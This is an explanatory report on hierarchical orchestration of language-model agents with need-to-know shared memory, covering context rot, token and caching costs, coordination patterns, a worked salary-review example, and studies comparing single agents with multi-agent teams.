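# Hierarchical orchestration of LLM agents with need-to-know shared memory: context length, cost and hidden information flow

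## What hierarchical orchestration and selective memory are

Hierarchical orchestration organises several large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) to work together on one job. A lead model, the orchestrator, divides the job, assigns the parts to models below it and combines their results. Selective memory means that each model receives only the information its part requires, a rule that armies and intelligence services have long called need-to-know.

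Developers adopt the arrangement because language models tend to work less reliably on long inputs, and because most programs should not have access to some of a company's data.

### Agents, and why their contexts grow

An agent is a language model that runs repeatedly with instructions and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or an email program. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, write an agent's run as a series of triples:

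$$(r_1, T_1, o_1), (r_2, T_2, o_2), \dots, (r_k, T_k, o_k)$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's written reasoning at step $i$, $T_i$ is the tools it calls, and $o_i$ is what the tools return. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the surrounding software has to supply steps 1 to 9 again for the model to take step 10. The software does this by keeping everything so far in one text, called the context, and appending each new result.

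That text grows fast. Each search in Xia and colleagues' experiments returns ten entries with titles, addresses and descriptions, and opening a page adds more. Research agents can make hundreds of tool calls for one hard question, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). Models read text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word, and the context window is the most tokens a model can take at once. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a hundred steps fill a 200,000-token window, about the size in three of the four models that Xia and colleagues tested. Claude Fable 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), has a window of a million tokens.

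### What long contexts do to reliability

"Context rot" is the decline in output quality as inputs get longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models in July 2025 and found that their output became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

Part of that problem has since gone away. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports results on a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar passages in a long text. Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor. Tasks that require combining many scattered pieces of information have remained difficult for longer. In GraphWalks, the model receives a network as a long list of connections and must trace paths through it. Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's June 2026 model, Mythos 5, scored 91.1 out of 100 on GraphWalks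 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse on longer inputs, and the answer affects what an orchestrator should leave out. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, attributed the drop to length itself. Across five models, performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. In one experiment, they hid the added tokens from the model but kept the gaps where the tokens had been, and performance still fell.

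Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that such gaps are themselves strange to a model, which never meets them in training. Liu planted a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and asked for the code. On one small model, neutral filler left accuracy at 0.96 or above all the way to 32,000 tokens, while hiding the same filler cost 46 percentage points. Filling the space with sentences of the same form as the planted one brought accuracy down to between 0.11 and 0.21. The explanation lies in how a model distributes its attention, the weight it gives each piece of text. The share that goes to the evidence is

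$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ scores how well the evidence matches the question and each $s_j$ does the same for another piece of text. A thousand irrelevant tokens have low scores and add little to the sum, but a few near-copies of the evidence can halve $a^*$. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, sentences about other things' codes did little harm.

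If Liu is right, a file with two different salaries for the same person may hurt a model's performance more than fifty pages of unrelated policy, and an orchestrator should prioritize avoiding contradictions over limiting length. But the evidence comes from models of at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task, and Liu acknowledges that length may still hurt reasoning.

A third possible cause is the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, and the steps depend on one another, it completes $H$ of them with probability about $r^H$. At 95% per step, an agent completes 16 steps 44% of the time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found roughly this pattern in nine models, most of them well behind the current best. Shortening the context made the agents perform worse, because they lost track of their earlier work. Giving a subtask to a fresh agent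 is different from cutting an agent's history, but Mittal's result is a reason not to assume that less context is always better.

In longer, more realistic web searches, Xia and colleagues saw something closer to giving up. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, more than half the runs of two large open models ended with no clear answer or with a wrong one that the model had marked as uncertain, long before the context window was full. These failures became more common as records of unsuccessful searches accumulated. Passing subtasks to separate agents raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy over three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, the largest gain among seven remedies. The same remedy raised GLM-4.7's average from 51.8% to 57.5%, the smallest gain of the seven, which suggests that some models are better at delegating than others.

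### One request, four agents

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its managers, and the head of a twelve-person department asks it to prepare this year's salary review and draft the letters.

The request goes to the orchestrator, which needs current salaries, performance ratings and, at the end, twelve letters. It first starts a payroll agent. This is a subagent, which is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a job and that has its own context. The text the orchestrator sends with the task is called the brief. Here, the brief contains twelve staff numbers and an instruction to return each person's base salary. The payroll agent queries the database, perhaps several times, and its context fills with whole records, including bank details and tax codes. The text it returns is called its report. The report is twelve lines long, and the orchestrator never reads the rest of the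 payroll agent's context. Meanwhile, a performance agent reads two years of written reviews and reports one rating per person.

The orchestrator applies the company's pay rules and writes the proposed salaries to shared memory, a store outside any one agent's context that several agents can read or write. It might be a database table or a folder. Once the department head approves the salaries, an email agent reads them from shared memory and drafts the letters.

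| Agent | Must know | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The request, pay rules and budget; each person's salary and rating | Bank details, tax codes, the full text of reviews |
| Payroll agent | Staff numbers; which pay figures to return | Ratings, reviews, proposed rises |
| Performance agent | Staff numbers, review period, rating scale | Salaries, the budget |
| Email agent | Recipient's name and address, new salary, start date, letter template | Ratings, reviews, the budget, anyone else's pay |

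The orchestrator has access to the most information because each rise depends on both pay and rating, so some agent has to combine the two. The last cell of the table is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an email agent that drafts all twelve letters in one context still has the other eleven people's salaries in that context when it writes the twelfth.

The orchestrator often decides how finely to divide the work, and it can divide it too finely. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) includes advice for sessions that start more subagents than the task needs.

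### Routes and shapes

Information moves through the salary assistant in briefs, reports and shared memory, which differ in who controls what is shared. The orchestrator writes the briefs, so it can withhold ratings from the payroll agent. Subagents write the reports, so if the payroll agent includes a bank account number, the orchestrator reads it before it can object. An agent that writes to shared memory may not know who will read the entry, or when. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) contrast a common pool with "distributed" memory, in which each agent keeps its own store and synchronises selectively. They place most real systems between the two and note that no standard yet specifies whether one agent may read another's long-term memory.

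Engineers call the pattern of permitted communication a topology. Ignoring the shared store, the salary assistant is a star, because its three subagents communicate only with the orchestrator. A tree adds layers. *The hierarchical teams pattern*, a worked example from the agent software company Letta, describes an executive agent that directs an engineering manager and a marketing manager, each with two workers below it. It recommends stopping at three or four layers. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. A chain from payroll to performance to email would suit the salary review poorly, because the salaries would have to pass through the performance agent, which doesn't need them. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other, so $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ links. The salary assistant would have six, compared with three in the star.

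The delegation tree shows which agent started which, with the orchestrator at the root. The information-flow graph shows which agents' outputs can influence which other agents through messages, shared memory or tools. It often contains connections that the tree lacks.

Letta's example has such connections. Its executive can message only managers, and workers cannot initiate messages, but agents at all three levels read and write the same archive, so a note from the backend engineer can reach the marketing team's designer without passing through either manager. Anthropic tested a looser arrangement with Fable 5.1, in which a lead agent starts subagents that see its instructions but never the original task description. Need-to-know is not strict here, because any subagent can message any other. For comparison, Anthropic also ran a plain mesh of five equal agents that all had the full task description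 and could message one another.

### Anthropic's five patterns

Hierarchy is one of several patterns for coordinating agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) sorts these patterns into five categories. It offers practical advice without measurements, and Anthropic sells the models, but the categories are clear.

The simplest is generator-verifier, in which one agent writes a draft and another checks it against stated criteria. They repeat this until the draft passes or they reach a limit. A verifier for the salary letters would need the approved pay table, so adding one would let another agent see salaries.

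This report covers the second pattern, orchestrator-subagent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, uses this pattern. Its main agent writes the code and sends subagents to search large collections of files and return only their distilled findings. The weakness is that one subagent's findings must pass through the orchestrator to reach another, and details are lost along the way.

Agent teams also have a coordinator, but the workers persist from one assignment to the next and build up knowledge of their area. This helps a worker that spends days moving one part of a large program to a new framework. It would suit the email agent poorly, because March's salaries would still be in its context when it wrote April's letters.

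On a message bus, agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers matching messages, so the sender doesn't have to specify recipients. Shared state removes the coordinator entirely. Agents read from a common store, act on what they find and write back to it, but they can end up responding to one another indefinitely.

Anthropic recommends starting with the orchestrator-subagent pattern for most uses. It also describes a common hybrid in which an orchestrator runs the overall job and agents share state for a part that needs close collaboration. The salary assistant is a modest version of that hybrid.

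### Two reasons for need-to-know

Anthropic also advises dividing work by the context each agent needs rather than by the type of work. This is need-to-know used to keep contexts short, and the test is whether a piece of information helps with the task. When the goal is secrecy, the test is whether the agent may have the information at all. A 300-page public staff handbook contains no secrets but is too long to paste into the email agent's brief, while a colleague's salary takes up only a few tokens but must stay out of the letter.

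Mistakes about relevance are also easier to fix than mistakes about secrecy. If the orchestrator leaves something useful out of a brief, the subagent does a worse job and the orchestrator can run it again, but once a salary has been emailed to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure. It is therefore reasonable to let a language model judge what is relevant, but probably not what is secret, which is why some designs put access rules in ordinary software.

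Summarizing shortens the context but doesn't always protect private information. Reducing two years of reviews to one rating does both. The summary "Rating 2, after a long illness" is nearly as short but discloses a medical fact.

Some methods of managing context undermine secrecy. OpenAI notes that repeated summarising can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Its coding tool, Codex, therefore lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. This is a sensible way to handle a full context, but the agent can still find a salary that has left the current window by searching for it.

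Restricting what each agent sees can also use more tokens. Starting a new email agent for each letter keeps it from seeing the other eleven salaries, but then twelve agents must each read the same template and instructions.

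## How dividing the work shortens context, and what it costs in total

Splitting twelve emails among twelve agents can raise or lower the total number of tokens read, depending on whether a single agent would write them all in one call. Suppose the template and instructions take up 3,000 tokens. Twelve agents each read them once, for a total of 36,000 tokens. A single agent that writes every email in one call reads only 3,000. If it writes one email per call and keeps the finished ones in its context, it rereads the instructions and all the earlier emails each time. At 500 tokens an email, that adds up to 69,000 tokens.

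### The arithmetic of re-reading

An agent that starts with $b$ tokens and gains $a$ tokens per call reads $b$ on its first call, $b + a$ on its second, and so on. Over $n$ calls it reads

$$nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term counts the starting text, which the agent reads $n$ times. The second term counts the re-reading of everything it has gathered since. This grows with the square of $n$, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the re-reading.

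An agent doing a research job of 100 calls might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and add 2,000 tokens to its context with each call. Its context never exceeds 203,000 tokens, but it reads 10.4 million in total because it rereads the context on every call (500,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, plus 9.9 million of accumulated material).

Suppose an orchestrator divides the same 100 calls among ten subagents. Each subagent makes ten calls and starts at 6,000 tokens, because it needs a 1,000-token brief on top of the instructions. It reads 60,000 + 90,000 = 150,000 tokens, and its context ends at 24,000. The orchestrator makes 11 calls, one to start each subagent and one to combine the results. It starts at 5,000 tokens and gains 1,000 per report, so it reads 110,000. The orchestrator and subagents together read 1.61 million tokens, and the single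 agent read about 6.5 times as many.

The saving comes from the squared term, since ten runs of ten calls involve about a tenth of the re-reading of one run of 100. It shrinks if the subagents need more calls in total than the single agent, as they may well do if they repeat one another's searches or if a brief leaves something out. At 30 calls each, the ten subagents and their orchestrator read 10.6 million tokens, slightly more than the single agent. As a rule of thumb, $k$ subagents can make about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many calls in total as the single agent before the saving is gone, or about three times as many for ten subagents.

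### Caching, price and time

If a call to a model begins with the same text as the previous call, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charges a lower "cached" rate for that text. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) gives list prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output.

At those rates, the single agent's bill covers 203,000 tokens at full price and the other 10.2 million at a tenth of the price, equivalent to 1.22 million full-price tokens. The divided job has more new text, 255,000 tokens, because every subagent reads its own copy of the instructions. But it has far less re-reading, so its bill is equivalent to 390,000 full-price tokens. Caching therefore cuts the saving from a factor of about 6.5 to about 3.1 and lowers the break-even point from about 30 calls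 per subagent to about 24.

| Measure | One agent | Orchestrator and ten subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Longest context | 203,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
| Total input | 10.4 million tokens | 1.61 million tokens |
| Price of input, with caching | $4.89 | $1.56 |
| Calls that must wait for one another | 100 | 111 if the subagents take turns, 12 if all ten run at once |

People who call a system "efficient" often conflate its longest context, total tokens and elapsed time. The longest context determines whether the job fits in the window and how severe context rot becomes. Total tokens are only a rough guide to price, because new, cached and written tokens cost different amounts. Elapsed time depends mostly on how many calls have to wait for others, so dividing a job and running the parts one after another can make it slower.

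The table also leaves out the cost of output tokens. The ten briefs and ten reports, which a single agent doesn't need to write, add 20,000 tokens and $0.40.

### Passing text through the orchestrator

Because output costs five times as much as new input, the way text gets from one subagent to another affects the total cost. Suppose the payroll agent produces a 10,000-token table that another subagent needs. If the table goes through the orchestrator, the payroll agent writes it in a report, the orchestrator reads it and writes it out again in a brief, and the second subagent reads the brief. This costs $0.48 at Sol's prices. The orchestrator also keeps both copies in its context and re-reads them on every later call.

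If the payroll agent instead writes the table to shared memory and the second subagent reads it there, the cost is $0.24. If a database tool copies the rows into shared memory without the model retyping them, the only cost is $0.04 for reading them.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the same advice in *AGENTCOST01-BP04 Design agent hierarchies and delegation patterns that reduce coordination overhead*. It warns that context relayed through a supervisor, its word for an orchestrator, is sent twice, and recommends that workers read shared context directly from memory. It also recommends describing each worker to the supervisor in under 200 tokens. In the worked example, ten descriptions of 1,000 tokens each would add 110,000 tokens over the orchestrator's 11 calls and double its input, while descriptions of 200 tokens would add 22,000.

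Frequent check-ins use many more tokens. If each of the ten subagents sent back a 1,000-token report after every call, the orchestrator alone would make 101 calls and read 5.6 million tokens. AWS suggests an alert when the supervisor's token use exceeds 15% of its workers' token use. In the worked example, the orchestrator's share is about 7%.

An orchestrator that relays data between subagents can leave out a column that the second subagent shouldn't see, whereas with shared memory, hiding that column depends on the store's access rules.

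### Why teams use more tokens anyway

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that in the company's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times more tokens than single agents on equivalent tasks. It attributes the extra tokens to duplicated context, messages between agents and summarising results for handoffs.

That result differs from the 6.5-fold saving because the worked example keeps the number of steps the same, while Anthropic kept the task the same. A team rarely does a task in the same number of steps as one agent. In the worked example, the team would use three times the single agent's tokens if each subagent made about 53 calls, and ten times as many if each made about 100, the number the single agent needed for the whole job.

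Dividing a short job also saves little re-reading. A single agent that finishes in ten calls reads 140,000 tokens, while ten subagents that needed three calls each, plus their orchestrator, would read 350,000 in total.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) shows both effects in one experiment. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. In the most expensive setup, Opus at maximum effort, the lead agent read a median of 17 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent, much as the formula predicts. But its subagents read another 224 million, and the mean cost per application rose from about $24 to $122.

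| Model and effort | Score, one agent → team | Cost per application | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the first of these score differences is statistically significant, and Vals AI ran each setup once. The times differ because the two leads organised the work differently. The Sol lead started its subagents in parallel within minutes, while the Opus lead usually planned how the parts would fit together and then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Anthropic also warns that teams often take longer overall, and says the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness rather than speed.

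### Three designs for keeping the main context short

If teams are often neither cheaper nor faster, the remaining argument for them is that they shorten the context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues from a single incident that a subagent is valuable for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. There are measurements for three research designs with the same goal, though the designers ran the tests themselves.

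**Context-Folding.** Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave a model two tools. With "branch", the agent opens a side context for a subtask and writes instructions for it. With "return", it closes the branch and leaves a short message about the outcome, and the software removes the steps in between from the main context. Branches run one at a time and can't open branches of their own. The agent was limited to 32,768 tokens of context at any moment and ten branches.

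The team, mostly from the Chinese company ByteDance, tested this on its Seed-OSS-36B model. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents to search, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. At first, folding did worse than giving the same model one context of 327,000 tokens. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and added penalties for doing bulky work in the main context and for straying outside a branch's subtask.

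After training, the folding agent scored 62.0% on the search questions and 58.0% on the bugs. A long-context agent also trained with reinforcement learning scored 54.0% and 57.4%. The gap on the bugs is three problems out of 500, so the evidence for an advantage comes almost entirely from the search questions.

On the search questions, the agent processed more than 100,000 tokens, but its main context ended at about 8,000. It made 19.2 tool calls per question, compared with 10.2 for the trained long-context agent. The teams that Vals AI tested also had shorter contexts but did more work.

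Folding doesn't restrict a branch to the information it needs, because the branch starts with everything in the main context. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the shared opening text can be read from the cache. But in the salary assistant, a payroll branch would see any performance ratings the main agent had already read.

*HMARS* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses small, cheap models (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B) to read a document and a strong model (GPT-5.1) to answer questions about it. It splits the document into regions of up to 16,384 tokens and assigns each to a subagent, which writes a short summary card. A "mid-agent" combines the cards from up to ten subagents into a map of their part of the document. When a question arrives, the mid-agent tells each subagent what to look for, each subagent picks relevant pages from its region, and GPT-5.1 answers from those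 pages alone.

HMARS answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.0% for GPT-5.1 when it received the whole document. The best competing method, which used an ordinary search to find 100 passages and a small model to rank them, scored 80.0%. On the long documents, GPT-5.1 read about 13,000 tokens per question under HMARS, including 99.4% of the passages the answers depended on.

The 13,000 figure excludes what the small models read, which is the entire document for every question. The omission matters little because these models use little compute. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations to read 100,000 tokens. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole HMARS query takes about $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and that reading the full document with GPT-5.1 takes $2.4 \times 10^{17}$.

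However, the test favours HMARS because, for the long documents, the designers kept only questions on which a standard search found at most half of the relevant passages. The longest of these documents had 120,000 tokens, or about eight regions, which one mid-agent can cover, so the experiment is weak evidence about taller hierarchies. Removing the mid-agents did lower the overall score to 74.8%. Letting them choose which subagents to consult lowered it to 76.2%, because a summary sometimes hid the relevant page.

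In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe Lossless Context Management, in which ordinary software manages the model's memory. A database keeps every message and tool result word for word, while the model's context contains recent messages and summaries of older ones. Each summary includes the identifiers of the originals. As summaries accumulate, the software summarises those too. It works in the background once the context passes a soft limit, and makes the agent wait if the context reaches a hard limit. If a summary is longer than the original, the software requests bullet points at half the length, and if that also fails, it cuts the text to 512 tokens.

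The main agent cannot expand a summary, so it must send a subagent to read the originals in the subagent's own context and report what it found. To prevent endless delegation, a subagent that delegates further must state what work it is keeping. For long lists, the software sends each item to a separate model call, 16 at a time, and saves the answers in a file, so the list never enters the agent's context.

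Ehrlich and Blackman's company, Voltropy, compared its LCM-based coding agent, Volt, with Claude Code on OOLONG, a test with tasks such as counting the entries in a long list that belong to a category. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6, with a smaller model for routine subtasks. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code scored slightly higher at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led at every length from 32,000 up, by 12.6 points at 512,000 and 4.3 at a million.

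Ehrlich and Blackman noticed that Opus sometimes recognised the public dataset and answered from memory, so they excluded those tasks. Before the exclusions, Volt led by 74.3 to 72.0. The exclusions were reasonable, but Volt's maker chose them, and about half of Volt's lead depends on them. The tasks also involve sorting separate items and counting them, which is exactly what LCM's list tool does, and few real projects divide so neatly.

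### One agent or several on the same budget

A team of agents that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent ought to do somewhat better, so it is more useful to compare them with the same resources. Several studies from 2026 attempt this.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. Since $M$ comes from $C$,

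$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that reads only the messages can't know more about the answer than one that reads the full context. In practice it may still do better, if the full context is so long or noisy that a model uses it badly. The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the information to begin with. It doesn't cover subagents that open web pages the single agent would never have reached.

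In Tran and Kiela's experiments, questions required several linked facts, and every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs at every budget except the smallest, which left almost no room for reasoning. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the best multi-agent design, a debate. But the budget didn't include prompts, so the comparison leaves out the re-reading that dominates the worked example.

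The comparison also depends on how the single agent is run. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies by letting the single agent answer several times and take a majority vote. Multi-agent systems had beaten one run of one agent in 123 comparisons, and they lost that advantage in 53 of them. In one of the studies, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7%.

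Debates are also dearer than they look, because agents read one another's messages. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If $r$ is one half, five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as twenty separate answers.

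Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that communication can add information only when agents hold different evidence. Need-to-know memory creates that condition, but agents must also share what they know and use what they hear. In an experiment with one open model, agents that each held part of the evidence did not do this when they debated a question with four possible answers, and they did worse than random guessing.

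Two other studies had similar results, with exceptions. In *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026), five of six multi-agent workflows scored 2.56 to 11.29 points lower than a single agent across ten benchmarks, with the same model and tools. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that design their own teams, and a vote over five answers from one agent usually beat them at less than a tenth of the cost.

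Jwalapuram and colleagues found an exception in a task that involved picking a few share prices out of large tables. They designed a team for it by hand, in which ordinary code directed the work, one agent extracted the prices, and another saw only those prices and did the calculation. This team gave the best balance of accuracy and cost with every model they reported on this task except GPT-4o.

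Much of this research uses older models and has agents debate rather than delegate. The closest test of an orchestrator with subagents is a coding study by Lyu and colleagues, which drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks. In both benchmarks, an agent builds a whole program and hidden tests grade it. In one, ProgramBench, the agent can also run a finished copy of the program and compare results.

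Subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the study, teams scored 84.2% on ProgramBench at $14.30 per task, and single agents scored 79.5% at $5.50. One task out of 30 accounted for more than half of the difference in scores. At equal spending, the team was far behind for a long time. After $3, the single agent had passed 76% of the tests and the team had passed 1%, because the team's pieces didn't yet form a working program.

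Lyu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents. Its input price is a twentieth of Sol's, but those teams scored lower than the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. HMARS got good results from small models, but it used them only to choose pages, while Luna had to write parts of a program.

On hard tasks, subagents brought a larger gain of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gain seems to have come from extra checking. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to test the finished copy thoroughly before writing any code, it gained 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while using subagents cost 275% more. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points and the testing instruction no longer helped, probably because the newer model already spends longer checking its work.

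Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a fresh context helps by itself. They took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued them either by resuming the same session or by clearing the agent's context every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were usually close. In one case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the only open item in its notes, while the fresh agents read the manual and looked for other faults.

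A new team that started from the same code did no better than the fresh sessions for the same money. So a single agent can get much of a subagent's benefit by clearing its context from time to time. These agents may have avoided the memory loss that Mittal saw because the program and notes were still on disk.

### When division still pays

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that many companies merge subagents back into the main agent. In its comparisons across several business customers, a single agent that loaded sets of instructions ("skills") as tasks required them frequently gave better results than a team, often more cheaply and quickly. One customer had a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Anthropic thinks companies often accumulate subagents because each department builds its own.

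*Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, by Neubig of the coding-agent project OpenHands, made a similar case earlier, when GPT-4o was among the leading models. In one example, a checking agent needs to search the code but can't, because the designer gave the search tool to another agent. Neubig adds that summaries lose details and that maintaining a separate prompt for each agent takes work. The alternative is one agent with general tools and all the prompts joined together. This lengthens the context, but Neubig expected caching and better models to reduce that disadvantage, and both caching and models have since improved.

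Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, and when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. According to its earlier guide, a lookup is worth delegating if it produces more than about 1,000 tokens and most of them are irrelevant to the main task. In the guide's example, a subagent reduces a customer's order history from over 2,000 tokens to a summary of 50 to 100. Agents tend to start having trouble choosing tools when they have around 20, although a search function that loads tools on demand may solve that without a second agent.

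Reading is easier to divide among agents than writing, because agents that write in parallel make small unstated choices about things like style or unusual cases, and these can conflict. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed in April 2026 that most multi-agent systems use subagents only to search or read.

None of these tests concerns secrecy. Skills keep a context short because the agent loads instructions only when it needs them, but everything it loads or looks up then stays in that one context. Neubig makes an explicit exception for cases where one agent has privileged information or agents act for different people, and the salary assistant is one. A single agent could probably finish the review in a few dozen calls for less money, but it would write each letter with everyone's bank details in its context.

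## What is lost when tasks go down and reports come up

Dividing the salary review keeps bank details out of the letters, but it also means no agent reads everything. The orchestrator condenses what it has read into a brief, and the subagent condenses its work into a report. Both texts are lossy, so the reader can't reconstruct the original from them. Each writer also has to guess what the reader will need without seeing the reader's context.

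### One missing date

Suppose the company's pay rules exclude anyone whose salary has changed in the last six months. The orchestrator has read the rules, but it asks the payroll agent only for twelve base salaries. One of the twelve got a promotion and a rise in the autumn. The payroll agent sees the new salary, $52,000, and the date it took effect, but reports only the salary. The orchestrator adds 4% and writes $54,080 to shared memory. The department head approves it because the figure looks reasonable, and the email agent drafts a letter promising a rise that the rules forbid.

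Each agent followed its instructions. The orchestrator hadn't passed on the rule, so the payroll agent had no reason to include the dates, and without them the orchestrator couldn't apply the rule. Twelve dates would have added fewer than 100 tokens to the report. Nothing looked wrong, so the orchestrator had no reason to rerun the payroll agent.

The inequality from Tran and Kiela applies to this report too, so the orchestrator couldn't determine when the twelve salaries changed by reasoning about them for longer.

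The question a subagent receives also affects what its report preserves. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, treat a summarising model as a noisy channel and estimate the mutual information between a text and its summary:

$$I(X; Z \mid Q)$$

where $X$ is the original text, $Z$ is the summary and $Q$ is the question that the summariser received. In a hierarchy, $Q$ is the brief, so a badly chosen question limits the report however well the subagent writes it. Of the summarising errors that He and colleagues examined, 36.3% were wrong answers and 33.3% were summaries with no answer. The other 30.4% left out necessary details, as the payroll report does.

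On questions about patient records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter summariser with a 7-billion-parameter one made the final answers 1.6 times as accurate and cut the summaries to less than a quarter of their length. Enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%. These are small, older models, but the result is a reason not to give subagents the cheapest model available.

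A subagent can also leave out the deciding fact by reporting only a conclusion. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that they match, both correctly report 50% whatever they saw, and neither learns anything. In a test with 60 combinations of order and product, pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the specifications gave 60. Similarly, the payroll agent should report the date rather than whether someone is "eligible", because it doesn't have the rule.

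### How much to put in a brief

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build and improve AI agents, includes a rare count of facts that orchestrators failed to pass on. Its orchestrator delegates coding to a subagent that sees only the brief the orchestrator writes for each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never put it in a brief. On compliance-review tasks, those builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others, though some of that gap may come from harder tasks. The count covers field names, which are easy to search for, but not lost rules or test conditions, so the true rate of omission is probably higher.

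The obvious remedy is to send the subagent everything. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, tested this on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Their orchestrator can only finish the job or start a subagent, for which it chooses an instruction, context, tools and a model. The experiment varied only the context. Subagents received the instruction alone, the orchestrator's whole history, or parts of that history selected by the orchestrator.

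Ruan and colleagues report average scores of 86% for the instruction alone, 84% for the whole history and 96% for the selection. Their results by level of difficulty don't quite match these averages. They add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection scores highest either way, but a lead of four tasks could easily be chance.

Their explanation for the lower scores is plausible. Subagents given only an instruction lacked the results and small clues from earlier steps. Subagents given the whole history had these, but also irrelevant material that made the context harder to use. A long history also contains abandoned guesses, which may do harm out of proportion to their length, as the competing river codes did in the earlier experiments on context rot.

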